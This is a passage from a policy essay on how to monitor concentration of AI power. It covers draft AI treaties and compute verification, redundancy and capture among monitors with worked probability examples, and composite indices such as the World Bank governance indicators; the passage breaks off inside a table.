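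But the panel had few alternatives. As Pilz and colleagues explain, market analysts sell subscriptions to their databases of AI clusters and seldom disclose their methods. The Top500, the traditional ranking of supercomputers, relies on voluntary entries, and Chinese owners stopped submitting theirs in 2022. Epoch AI publishes its formulas, errors and margins of uncertainty, so outsiders can find out that the 75% figure rests on a small sample. The panel should have included those margins, which it could have done easily.

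A second group that counts data centres independently would answer the criticism better. The images are for sale and many of the permits are public, so a university with a modest budget could start with the twenty largest sites and see whether it gets the same answers. It could not find out who rents the chips. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI proposes giving national statistical offices more access to developers' data, with privacy safeguards, to track AI's economic effects. The same access could reveal who uses the compute, if governments with large AI industries agreed to ask for that information.

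The panel could also study concentration in more depth. It says the question of who owns the AI supply chain and collects the profits may deserve deeper study, but the briefs it lists as possible next steps are on the environment, child safety, governance instruments, and uses of AI in areas such as space, the courts and finance. The list is not final, and nothing in the resolution would stop the panel from adding a brief on concentration.

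## Draft AI treaties that pair an inspectorate with national intelligence

The UN panel can't make anyone disclose who uses the world's AI chips. Inspectors could find out more if governments let them in, and several researchers have proposed treaties under which governments would admit them. No government has adopted any of these proposals. All of them borrow from nuclear arms control, and the most detailed one ties its inspectors more closely to national intelligence services than the IAEA does.

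### An IAEA for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would check whether countries regulate their own AI developers properly. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and spread the technology's benefits. It would grow out of the AI safety institutes that the United States, Britain and other mostly allied governments have set up. Testing frontier models would come first and trial inspections of data centres last.

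A second treaty would give countries a reason to join by barring those without agency-certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips. There are few suppliers who could undercut the ban. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He concedes that the scheme would be much less attractive if developers could train frontier models on scattered or modest hardware.

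He also suggests that the United States and its allies build frontier AI in a joint project with companies. The governments behind the agency would then own some of the most powerful systems it oversaw, which is a problem if the agency is meant to watch concentrations of power.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, published the full text of a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until developers can build it safely.

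The ban works by limiting computation. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

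A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and collect evidence. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would sit above it. The two countries would appoint the technical body's head and set and pay its budget, and each could veto its decisions. The drafters compare this council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, although no country has a veto on that board.

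Each member would use its national technical means to check the others, and would promise not to interfere with theirs or deliberately hide anything from them. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar promises in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and New START repeated them in 2010. These promises let each side check the other without asking permission each time. The Cold War clauses mainly protected satellites and other remote sensors. The new draft also counts cyber operations as national technical means, so a literal reading might forbid a country to stop a rival from hacking its data centres. However, the draft protects only methods consistent with international law, and lawyers could dispute which cyber operations meet that condition.

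The United States and China would also each run a separate verification effort, built on their intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The drafters believe that neither country would accept an international verdict that its own analysts couldn't check. Their precedents are the American–Soviet missile treaties, which left verification to the two governments. The duty to pass on raw data more closely resembles the one in the nuclear test-ban treaty, although the test-ban organisation must supply all its members rather than just two countries.

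This arrangement would protect well against a doctored finding. If Chinese pressure made the technical body drop an awkward result, American analysts would already have the data, as would Chinese analysts if the pressure came from the United States.

Any member could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host would have 24 hours to grant access and would have to accept no more than 20 such visits a year. The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses its most important rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, whereas the draft requires every council member to agree. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, while other countries could not. Refusing would carry some risk, because the draft allows members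 to answer credible evidence of a violation with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, though strikes between two nuclear powers are hard to believe.

Finally, members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Satellites reveal little about work inside a military base, but some people working there may be frightened enough to report it. The drafters note that IAEA safeguards contain no such protection. The precedents they cite include a 1992 American law that offered visas to up to 750 scientists from the former Soviet Union.

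### Six layers, three of them unfinished

Baker and colleagues ask how anyone could prove what a large cluster has been doing. Organisations would declare which large clusters they own and how they use them. Verifiers would then check that the declared work happened and followed the rules, that the same chips did nothing else, and that nobody had hidden other large clusters. The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle make all of these checks. It doesn't specify who should run them. Most require access that only the host country can grant, so they would suit an international body.

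| Layer | How it works | Who could run it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep tamper-resistant records of their work | International body | Serious unsolved security problems |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | International body | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place, and trusted computers rerun samples | International body | Unsolved technical problems |
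| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | International body, or a state with less success | Usable soon, reliability unclear |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff | International body | Usable soon, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Spying, interception and hacking | A state alone | In use, reliability unclear |

The layers that depend on people are the most ready because they need no complex new technology. Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed more than 1,200 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that this advantage will shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

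Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could set up a chip register and begin physical inspections within a year, but that chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away. A year later, the draft agreement, which has the same lead author, reported no significant progress on such built-in controls and estimated they were another two to five years away.

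Scher and Thiergart's most promising shortcut needs no new chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Each group could still run a chatbot, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the connections by looking at the cables, without seeing any code.

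Precision is a bigger problem than these lists suggest. A verifier who relies on sensors has to show that the chip-hours unaccounted for are too few for a banned training run. By the draft agreement's figures, a training run at the upper limit takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million a month, so an operator who accounted for 95% of them could have hidden a banned run in the remaining 360,000.

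Baker and colleagues designed their layers to catch much larger violations, in which thousands of chips run for months. Two thousand chips running for two months supply about ten times the chip-hours that the banned run needs. The sensors could therefore work as intended and still miss a violation of the draft agreement.

### What outsiders can see

Large sites are the easiest to find. A hundred thousand H100s could reach the draft's upper limit in about three hours, but their buildings and power supply would reveal them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably also find sites with 10,000 chips. A site with 1,000 chips would need 12 days, and satellites are only somewhat useful for finding it. With 100 chips, the run would take four months, and investigators would have to rely on sales records, smuggling networks, informants and inspections.

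Satellite images can also expose misleading announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centres in Memphis and in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates with the companies' statements, and found inconsistencies. But images don't show the chips, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can reliably distinguish AI data centres from others.

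A government that wanted to hide a large project could also split it across several sites. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of ordinary data centres have that much capacity. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Tracking works better for new chips than for old ones because, Scher and colleagues estimate, smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

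None of this reveals who uses the computers or for what. Finding that out requires contracts, activity records, on-site inspectors or someone willing to talk. Outside observation therefore helps most in estimating how much compute exists and where, which private groups can already do without a treaty.

### Two countries with the fullest view

The main objection to the draft agreement as a way to track power is that the two strongest AI states would see the most and everyone else would depend on them. Other members might receive summaries of tests on AI models, and the council could show sensitive information to those it invited to its meetings, but none of them would have a right to the full data. The head of the technical body could publish detailed test results only if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, and the council could dismiss the head.

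The agreement would also give the United States and China more power. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve every training run between the two limits, anywhere in the coalition, so a Brazilian university with a few dozen chips might need permission from both countries. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medicine, but the council's members could veto the exemption.

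The drafters' reasons are practical. They argue that no agreement would work without the United States and China, that both would insist on doing their own analysis, and that a small council can act quickly. An international body with its own spies would also be unprecedented. The drafters admit that their scheme could help authoritarian governments, but they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous because it might leave between one and ten people in control of it. If they are right about superintelligence, that is a good argument for an agreement, but it doesn't show that two countries should run it.

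Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the rivalry between the United States and China, since each would want to catch the other cheating. This is plausible for a secret training run, which would threaten the other side, but less reliable for concentration of power within either country. The US government may know that one company has become indispensable to its military and see no reason to tell anybody. The Chinese government may prefer to keep quiet about American companies if the US government does the same for Chinese ones.

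The obvious remedy is to give all members the same data, as the test-ban treaty does. Governments would resist sharing training code or model weights this way, because every additional recipient could leak them. Sharing who owns chips and where they are should be easier. Baker and colleagues regard this information as much less sensitive, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Smaller countries have more to fear from disclosing locations, as Iran's experience with declared nuclear sites suggests. In fact, one advantage the draft agreement lists is that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable. Members could reduce this danger by sharing each owner's total with one another and giving exact addresses only to the inspectors.

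Equal access to data would not help countries that lack the analysts to use it, so members would probably also need a shared team of analysts. Baker and colleagues mention a related compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The council's rules also need to change. The council could give seats to more countries, which the draft allows, and bar members from voting on inspections of their own territory, which the draft doesn't provide for.

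### What a monitor of power could reuse

These proposals would verify limits on AI development but would not measure who holds power. A country could obey every rule in the draft agreement while a single company ran all its permitted AI, or while its government used existing models to spy on the whole population. The chip register would record the chips' locations, quantities, types, serial numbers and connections, but the draft does not require it to list the customers who rent them. Baker and colleagues largely exclude the ownership structures of AI companies, so the declarations they propose could show which company owns a cluster without showing who controls that company.

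The register would still be a good starting point if it also named owners and main customers. Monitors could use chipmakers' sales records to check whether it was complete, and protected whistleblowers could report false entries or hidden customers. The promise not to interfere with outside observation would also be useful, especially if it covered both governments and private researchers who buy satellite images. A monitor of power would have much less use for training code, limits on research or the right to bomb a data centre, which governments would find hardest to accept.

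Some of this could begin without a ban. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual path in which the United States and China first track chips and make limited declarations, then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. Other countries would join later with voluntary disclosures in a standard format. For tracking power, the order should probably be different, because in the first years of confidential exchange only the two governments would have this view of each other's AI industries.

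## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much protection several monitors give

The draft agreement on superintelligence would let the United States and China see everything and veto almost anything. None of the existing systems is that unequal, but in each one somebody can withhold evidence, money or consent.

| System | Who measures | Who issues the verdict | Who pays | Who can block | Can nodes publish directly? |
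|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Research groups outside its control | Scientists, with governments approving the summary | Governments, mostly voluntarily | Any member, over the summary, dates and budget | Yes |
| IAEA | Its own inspectors, helped by national intelligence | Secretariat on the evidence, Board on compliance | Members, through compulsory dues | The inspected country, by refusing access | Yes, but governments choose what to reveal |
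| Test-ban organisation | Stations run by host countries | Each government for itself | Members, through dues | Host countries, over data; nine non-ratifiers, over inspections | Yes |
| Famine monitoring | Aid agencies, governments, FEWS NET | Working groups, and a review committee for famine | Donors for the IPC, the US government for FEWS NET | Governments, by refusing permits; FEWS NET's funder | Yes, unless the funder objects |
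| Argentina, 2007–15 | INDEC, consultancies, provinces, researchers abroad | INDEC | The government for INDEC | The government, through dismissals and fines | Only from abroad or through legislators |
| UN panel on AI | Epoch AI, the OECD and others | The panel's 40 members | Four named donors, with help from UN bodies | Companies, by withholding data | Yes |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence | An international body and two intelligence services | An executive council, and the two governments for themselves | The United States and China | The United States or China | Other members would lack the full data |

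Governments pay for most of this work, including work that contradicts them, so public money alone is a poor sign of capture. The number of funders is a better sign. The IAEA rejected the Niger letters even though they came from the country that pays a quarter of its budget. FEWS NET, which has a single funder, took down an alert within days of that funder asking it to.

### A single veto does more damage than membership

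State membership often gives a body influence and also exposes it to capture. The IPCC is the clearest case. Delegates can't easily disown a sentence they have approved, but their power to approve sentences also lets them strike sentences out. In Argentina, payments on inflation-linked bonds followed INDEC's index because INDEC was the state's own statistics office, which also meant the government could replace the woman who ran the index. The draft agreement would carry weight because two great powers stood behind it, but either of them could stop it.

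In other cases, governments that objected could not block a hub's findings. The IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 despite three votes against. No government sits on the Famine Review Committee, yet its findings carry wide authority, and it continued to publish them after Sudan's withdrawal. Governments that belong to a hub control it only if its rules let one member stop all the others.

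A consensus rule makes agreement harder to reach. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement, gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each of which works 99% of the time. The whole process works only 36.6% of the time, because it fails if any step fails. Similarly, if each of the IPCC's 195 members had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, independently of the rest, all of them would accept it only 14% of the time. Real governments bargain and act in groups, so they agree far more often than that, but each additional member can still veto the text.

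Majority voting has a different drawback, because a government that lost the vote has not committed to anything. The United States voted against appointing the UN's AI panel, and its diplomats can disregard the panel's reports without contradicting themselves. A hub can bind a government to a finding only with that government's consent, and consent means little if the government could not have refused. It is therefore hard to give governments membership without risking capture if the aim is to commit them to a text, and easier if the aim is for the hub's findings to be believed. The Famine Review Committee has earned trust through its published thresholds and its record of rejecting weak evidence, including FEWS NET's.

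### Who can see a node's evidence

Argentina is the closest case to a test of whether monitors protect anyone when they can't publish. Fines stopped private consultancies from publishing their estimates, but the estimates kept some influence because legislators with immunity announced them instead. FEWS NET's experience shows that the freedom to publish has to be protected from everyone who could take it away, including a funder.

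Nodes can still protect some parties without being able to publish directly. Under the American–Soviet missile treaties, each government checked the other with its own instruments and did not need to convince the public. The draft agreement would protect the United States and China in the same way. It would protect others only if one of the two decided to disclose what it found, and the Syrian case shows how long governments can withhold evidence.

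A monitor protects the people who can see its evidence, so publishing a conclusion without most of that evidence, as METR and Argentina's legislators did, is also worth less than it seems. Publishing directly to the public matters because it can extend that protection to everyone.

### Why action lags behind detection

Detection came years before action in several of these cases. Former INDEC staff published a realistic estimate of Argentine inflation more than eight years before INDEC did. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran four years after the exposure of Natanz. After its samples proved North Korea's declaration wrong, the IAEA requested a special inspection, which North Korea never allowed.

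Other responses were quick. The Security Council tightened sanctions on North Korea eight days after the 2017 test, and the IPCC expressed regret for its glacier claim about two months after the dispute became public. The speed of a response depended mostly on who had to act. In Argentina, only the government that had falsified the index could correct it. An inspection required North Korea's consent, but sanctions did not. Better instruments would not have shortened the long delays, because the evidence was already good by then.

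The slow cases may get more attention than they deserve, because a fault fixed within a week leaves little record. The delay can also come from detecting the fault, as with the false drop in ocean temperatures in 1945, which researchers did not explain until 2008. But a four-year delay is especially harmful when tracking power, because whoever is gaining power can use those years to make correction harder.

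### Redundancy and its limits

The case for several monitors comes from engineering. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes his solution, which was to feed the same data into several identical machines and accept the answer most of them gave. A system built this way can be more reliable than any of its parts.

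The political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to government in 1969. He argued that each additional backup multiplies reliability, whereas reformers tended to treat overlapping agencies as waste. If one agency fails 10% of the time, two independent ones both fail 1% of the time and three fail 0.1% of the time. Landau also thought overlap was necessary for noticing mistakes. According to a passage in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. In its later post, the blog gives the example of rocket launches, for which it reports the Pentagon was paying over $400 million on average. It argues that nobody would have known a launch could cost less than $100 million if SpaceX had not built a competing rocket.

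Landau's arithmetic suits accidents, such as broken vacuum tubes, better than capture, where someone may be trying to make the other monitors fail too. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, the economists Laffont and Martimort (1999) model regulators who would willingly make a corrupt deal with the company they oversee. They find that splitting the tasks and the means of observation among several regulators can reduce the harm each can do, and that competition between regulators makes collusion easier to prevent. This result holds when regulators offer terms that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances, but it may fail when they risk offering terms that only some companies would accept.

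That is encouraging for a paired design, but bribery was not the main problem in any of the seven systems. Splitting a monitor into several makes capture harder only if the captor has to deal with each one separately. A company that wants to bribe five monitors has to pay each of them, but a government may need only one law to intimidate them all, as happened with Argentina's consultancies.

Each monitor may also work less hard when there are several. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political superior who decides how many agencies should handle a task, after which each agency chooses its policy or how much effort to make. In the model, extra agencies help when their aims differ from the superior's. They help less if even one of them largely shares those aims, and then several agencies can do worse than one, because each may leave the work to the others.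 Suppose a single monitor would catch 90% of abuses. If a second joins and both relax until each independently catches 65%, together they catch only 88% (1 − 0.35²), at twice the cost.

Gailmard, in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, finds a similar problem among overseers. Checking takes effort, but all the overseers learn what any one of them discovers, so each has a reason to wait for the others to check, and together they can end up checking too little. Climate research has a mild version of this problem. Sharing the Met Office's sea temperatures is sensible and saves money, but it leaves fewer people with a reason to ask how sailors took the readings.

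Ting adds that a superior who can shut down a bad agency may not need a backup agency. That is true if the superior wants honest results. But when the agency monitors power, the threat of closure is one of the dangers a second monitor is meant to guard against.

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make nuclear sites less secure. He worried that guards would shirk, that some errors would affect all the guards at once, and that people would take more risks because they felt protected. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of these three mechanisms. Counting monitors is therefore a bad way to measure protection, though this doesn't mean that a single monitor is generally safer.

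### Five monitors with one funder

The effect of a shared weakness is easy to calculate. Suppose five nodes each have a 30% chance of falling silent over some period, whether because of a lost grant, a lawsuit or a company that stops cooperating. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real monitor. If the five risks are independent, the chance that all the nodes fall silent is tiny:

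0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or 0.24%

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, and a common-cause failure violates that assumption. Downer gives two examples. A Boeing 747 can fly on one engine, but in 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four over the Indian Ocean when it flew into volcanic ash. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 encountered a number too large for it to handle and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it shut down too, and the rocket broke apart.

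Using different designs helps protect against shared failures, but only in the parts that differ. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook mentions a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah power plant in which motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps both had trouble with their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. Temperature records that apply different statistics to the same ship readings are similarly vulnerable to errors in those readings.

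The handbook also describes a simple way to include shared risks, called the beta-factor model. It divides a component's total chance of failure, Q, into an independent part and a part that strikes every component at once:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the fraction of the risk that comes from the common cause. Suppose all five nodes depend on one funder, and there is a 10% chance that the funder pulls out and silences them all. If each node's total risk is still 30%, β is one third. The chance that a node falls silent for reasons of its own, when the funder stays, is then 22.2%, because 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.222) = 0.3. The chance that all five fall silent becomes:

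0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222⁵ ≈ 0.1005, or about 10%

Each node is as reliable as before, but total silence is now about forty times as likely. Adding five more nodes with the same funder would leave the chance of total silence at 10%. With only two nodes that share nothing, it would be slightly lower, at 9% (0.3²), and with three it would be 2.7%. Finding a second funder for the existing nodes is therefore likely to help more than founding another node.

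The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that every shared shock affects every component. The NRC's own reactor models use a more detailed method that also covers shocks to two or three components in a larger group. Partial shocks are common among monitors too. Moreno's fines silenced consultancies in Buenos Aires but could not reach PriceStats in the United States. If monitors are spread across countries, funders and data sources, one event may disable several of them and still leave others able to report it.

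### Adding a hub

Now add a hub with a separate 20% chance of capture, and assume that a captured hub suppresses whatever it receives. If findings can reach the public only through the hub, the public hears nothing when the hub is captured or when all the nodes are silent:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1005 ≈ 0.28, or 28%

If the nodes can publish directly, and the hub can also report on its own, both have to fail before the public hears nothing:

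0.2 × 0.1005 ≈ 0.02, or 2%

This improvement comes partly from direct publication and partly from the hub's own evidence, which the second calculation also adds. Without its own measurements, even an honest hub has nothing new to report once its nodes stop reporting. The following table separates the two effects.

| Chance that the public hears nothing | Hub depends on its nodes | Hub has its own evidence |
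|---|---|---|
| Nodes publish only through the hub | 28% | 20% |
| Nodes publish directly | 10% | 2% |

Direct publication lowers the risk by 18 percentage points in either column. But only a hub with its own inspectors, like the IAEA, can get the risk down to 2%. The IPCC and the UN's AI panel rely on others for their measurements, so under the same assumptions their risk would be 10%.

The 2% also assumes that the hub and the nodes fail for unrelated reasons. If whatever silences the nodes also captures the hub, the chance of losing both rises back to 10%, even if the hub's total risk stays at 20%. A single government can threaten both, as the United States has by leaving the IPCC while proposing cuts to NOAA's climate work.

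Downer describes a related weakness in engineering. Some mechanism has to detect that a part has failed and switch to the backup, and any backup for that mechanism would need another mechanism to manage it. He quotes a report to the US aviation regulator which concluded that some such mechanisms "just have to work correctly". A hub that decides which node to believe is in a similar position. If the nodes publish their findings directly, readers can compare them without relying on the hub.

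### When nobody believes the lone node

The 2% figure understates the risk of failure, because the calculation counts any published warning as a success. In 18% of cases the hub is captured and at least one node still publishes a warning, so the public hears the node contradict the recognised authority. If governments believe the node only half the time, the risk of failure rises to 11%. If they believe it a quarter of the time, the risk is almost 16%, not much better than the 20% for a hub whose nodes can't publish at all.

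David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed if they strengthen salience, credibility and legitimacy at the same time. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines information as salient if it is relevant to decision-makers, credible if it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if its producers were fair and considered the interests of those concerned.

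A node that contradicts a captured hub usually has credibility but lacks some legitimacy. Cavallo's inflation figures were more accurate than INDEC's, but no Argentine law or institution had asked for them. A hub can instead have legitimacy but omit relevant information. The IPCC's approval sessions give its summary legitimacy, but in Berlin delegates dropped figures that many readers would have found highly relevant in order to reach agreement. A paper by Cash, Clark and Alcock examines such trade-offs in cases that include El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries.

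Pairing can be useful even when no one has captured the synthesizer or the monitors, partly because the monitors can concentrate on being right and the synthesizer on being accepted, so no single body has to excel at both. The arrangement is weakest when the synthesizer and the monitors disagree, because a decision-maker then has to choose between an accurate source and an accepted one.

Before that happens, nodes can improve their chances of being believed. Outsiders had a reason to trust FEWS NET because it used the IPC's thresholds, Berkeley Earth because its founder was sceptical, and PriceStats because The Economist chose to print its figures.

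### The cost of false alarms

More monitors also make more mistakes. Suppose each of five nodes has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given period, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226, or 23%

If the period is a month, the public can expect at least one false alarm in 95% of years. A company or government that wanted people to ignore the monitors would only need to compile a list of these failures. False alarms can also be dangerous. Downer cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety and backup devices in the American missile-warning system nearly set off nuclear wars.

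One remedy is to wait until two nodes agree. The chance that two or more raise a false alarm in the same period is only 2.3%, or about 24% over a year of monthly assessments. Waiting for agreement raises the risk of missing a real abuse, but only slightly in the example with the shared funder, where the chance that fewer than two nodes can speak is 10.9%, compared with 10.0% that none can. Almost all of that risk comes from the funder's departure, which silences every node under either rule.

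This remedy also depends on the nodes being independent. If all five use the same flawed data, and that data produces a false alarm 2% of the time, they will all raise the false alarm together, and requiring more confirmations cannot push the rate below 2%. Requiring agreement also makes it easier for a captor to stop a warning, because they then need to silence only four nodes instead of all five.

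In famine monitoring, the Famine Review Committee examines the evidence behind an alarm instead of counting how many monitors agree, so it can catch a fault that several of them share. But such a review needs skilled people with access to the data, and anyone who has captured the hub can use the review to suppress a true alarm.

### Combining sources by formula

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine sources without a committee judging each case. They rate more than 200 economies on six aspects of government, such as the rule of law and the control of corruption. The Bank takes all the data from 35 existing sources, including surveys of households and business managers, and expert ratings from charities, companies and international organisations.

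As Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, explain, the method treats each source as an imperfect signal of something nobody can observe directly. For a given country:

source's score = α + β × (g + ε)

Here g is the true quality of governance, ε is the source's error, and α and β adjust for the scale that the source uses. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the reactor model.) The unit of g is one standard deviation across countries, so most countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5, with the world average at zero. Removing α and β puts every source on this common scale. The estimate for the country is then a weighted sum of the rescaled scores, in which source k has the weight:

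wₖ = (1/σₖ²) ÷ (1 + Σ 1/σⱼ²)

The term σₖ² is the variance of the source's errors, and the sum runs over all the sources that cover the country. Precise sources get more weight. The 1 in the denominator pulls the estimate towards the world average when there is little evidence. The estimate comes with a margin of error, within which the true value should lie nine times out of ten:

margin = ±1.64 ÷ √(1 + Σ 1/σⱼ²)

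A country might have two sources, one that scores it 1.2 with an error variance of 0.5 and another that scores it 0.4 with a variance of 1. Their weights are 2/4 and 1/4, so the estimate is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The margin is 1.64 ÷ √4, or ±0.82. The Bank publishes the margins, the weights and nearly all the steps in between.

The formula assumes that the sources make independent errors. Suppose four sources each have an error variance of 1. The formula gives a margin of ±0.73. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the margin should be ±1.02, even with the best possible weights. If three of the sources copy the fourth, there is only one source, and the margin should be ±1.16. The published margin of ±0.73 would be more than a third too narrow.

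Correlated errors can also distort the weights. The method estimates a source's precision largely from how well it agrees with the others, so sources that make the same mistake look precise and get more weight instead of less. For a related reason, the Bank does not merge the six ratings into one overall score. Many sources feed several of the ratings, so the ratings could agree only because they share a source's bias.

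Kaufmann and Kraay looked for signs of this problem. They reasoned that commercial risk-rating firms might copy one another but were less likely to share errors with surveys of business managers. If the firms copied, their ratings should agree with one another more than with the surveys. In five of the six aspects of governance, the firms' ratings did not show this pattern, and agreement among the firms did not grow over time. But the test can't detect a mistake that raters and managers share, for instance because both read the same news about a corruption scandal or an economic boom. Kaufmann and Kraay call the evidence "suggestive, not conclusive".

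The World Bank revised the method in December 2025. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for the weights but allows the world average to change over time. It also drops two sources, the US State Department's report on human trafficking and a database from the French development agency, because each was produced by a single government. Dropping them reduces one risk of capture, although the Bank's own ratings of its member countries still have relatively large weights.

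Jiang and colleagues report that leaving out any one source hardly changes the results, which always correlate with the full version at 0.96 or higher. This shows that no single source dominates, but it doesn't show that the sources are independent. If four sources copied one another, removing one would change very little, because the other three would repeat its errors. Their sensitivity checks don't include Kaufmann and Kraay's test for correlated errors.

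The indicators are much better at comparing countries than at detecting change, even with margins of error that may be too narrow. More than 60% of country pairs differed significantly in 2024. But Kaufmann and Kraay found that only 0.2% of year-to-year changes were significant, and only 13% of changes from 1996 to 2023. A country could deteriorate for years before its score moved by more than the margin of error. Anyone who needs an early warning would do better to watch the individual sources as well, particularly those that measure something directly and update often.

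## How a paired design could track AI power

Nobody yet appears to produce indicators of AI power comparable to the World Bank's governance indicators. Stanford's AI Index scores countries on eight subjects, such as research, infrastructure and public opinion, but a country could score well even if one company ran all its AI. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators to rate how much AI developers disclose, so a developer could score well while taking over its market. Epoch AI, the OECD and METR each measure a part of AI power, but none combines the parts.

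### The AI Power Disparity Index

Rachel Kim and four colleagues proposed *The AI Power Disparity Index* in 2025 to fill this gap. They treat power as a relationship between two actors, since a cloud company may have a lot of power over one ministry and none over another. For each actor A and each actor B, they would record six things, most of them taken from the political scientist Robert Dahl:

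- the bases of A's power, meaning resources such as chips or money
- the means by which A uses them, for example a threat to withdraw a service
- the scope, or which of B's actions A can affect
- the degree, or how much A changes the probability of each action
- the cost to A of exerting influence
- the cost to B of complying

Suppose a ministry has a 20% chance of dropping an audit requirement if left alone and a 50% chance if its cloud supplier objects. The degree is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

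The researchers start with four groups of actors: technology companies, governments, academia and civil society. Each group can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relationships and 72 entries. They suggest the final index might list ten technology companies separately. With 13 actors there would be 156 relationships and 936 entries, and more if a company can affect several of a government's decisions.

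The proposal doesn't include a formula for combining the entries, some of which may not be comparable. Experts from all four groups would settle the design through the Delphi method. They would answer questionnaires anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers, and repeat the process until their answers stopped changing. Anonymity helps because someone from a small charity may hesitate to contradict a large company in person.

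The degree of power is the hardest entry to fill in, because nobody can observe what the ministry would have done without pressure. Chips and money are much easier to count, but the researchers say that treating resources as power is a common mistake. A working monitor would probably have to start with resources anyway and ask experts what the owners of those resources can do with them. Companies would then have good reason to influence the experts, and the proposal already gives companies seats among the experts.

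### Who collects and who analyses

*Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, a Global Observatory article by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University, describes how the UN has divided the work of monitoring other risks.

| Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Scope | Examples in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN | Global | IPCC, World Bank |
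| UN | UN | National | Famine classification |
| National bodies | National bodies, then the UN | Both | Epidemic reports, nuclear self-assessments |
| UN | National bodies | Both | Open databases of the UN and World Bank |

Some of the examples fit loosely, since the IPCC collects no data and governments often help classify famines. A bigger problem for tracking power is that the table lists only the UN and national bodies. If national bodies measured it, the US government would report on its own dependence on AI companies, and the Chinese government on its own surveillance. Fournier-Tombs expects some national reports to be late or incomplete because of bureaucracy or low priority, but a government that was gaining power would have a stronger reason to leave things out.

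She also suggests that observatories at the OECD or UNESCO could use a fixed set of indicators to measure AI risks in many countries and supply the results to the UN panel. That comes close to a paired design, but both organisations belong to governments, so it would also need some monitors that don't.

### Which monitor could measure what

No single node could cover every kind of AI power. The table below assigns each indicator to bodies that could plausibly measure it, and marks what is visible in open sources.

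| Indicator | Suitable nodes | Visible in open sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Epoch AI and a second group that counts sites separately | Partly: owners of many large sites, but seldom their customers |
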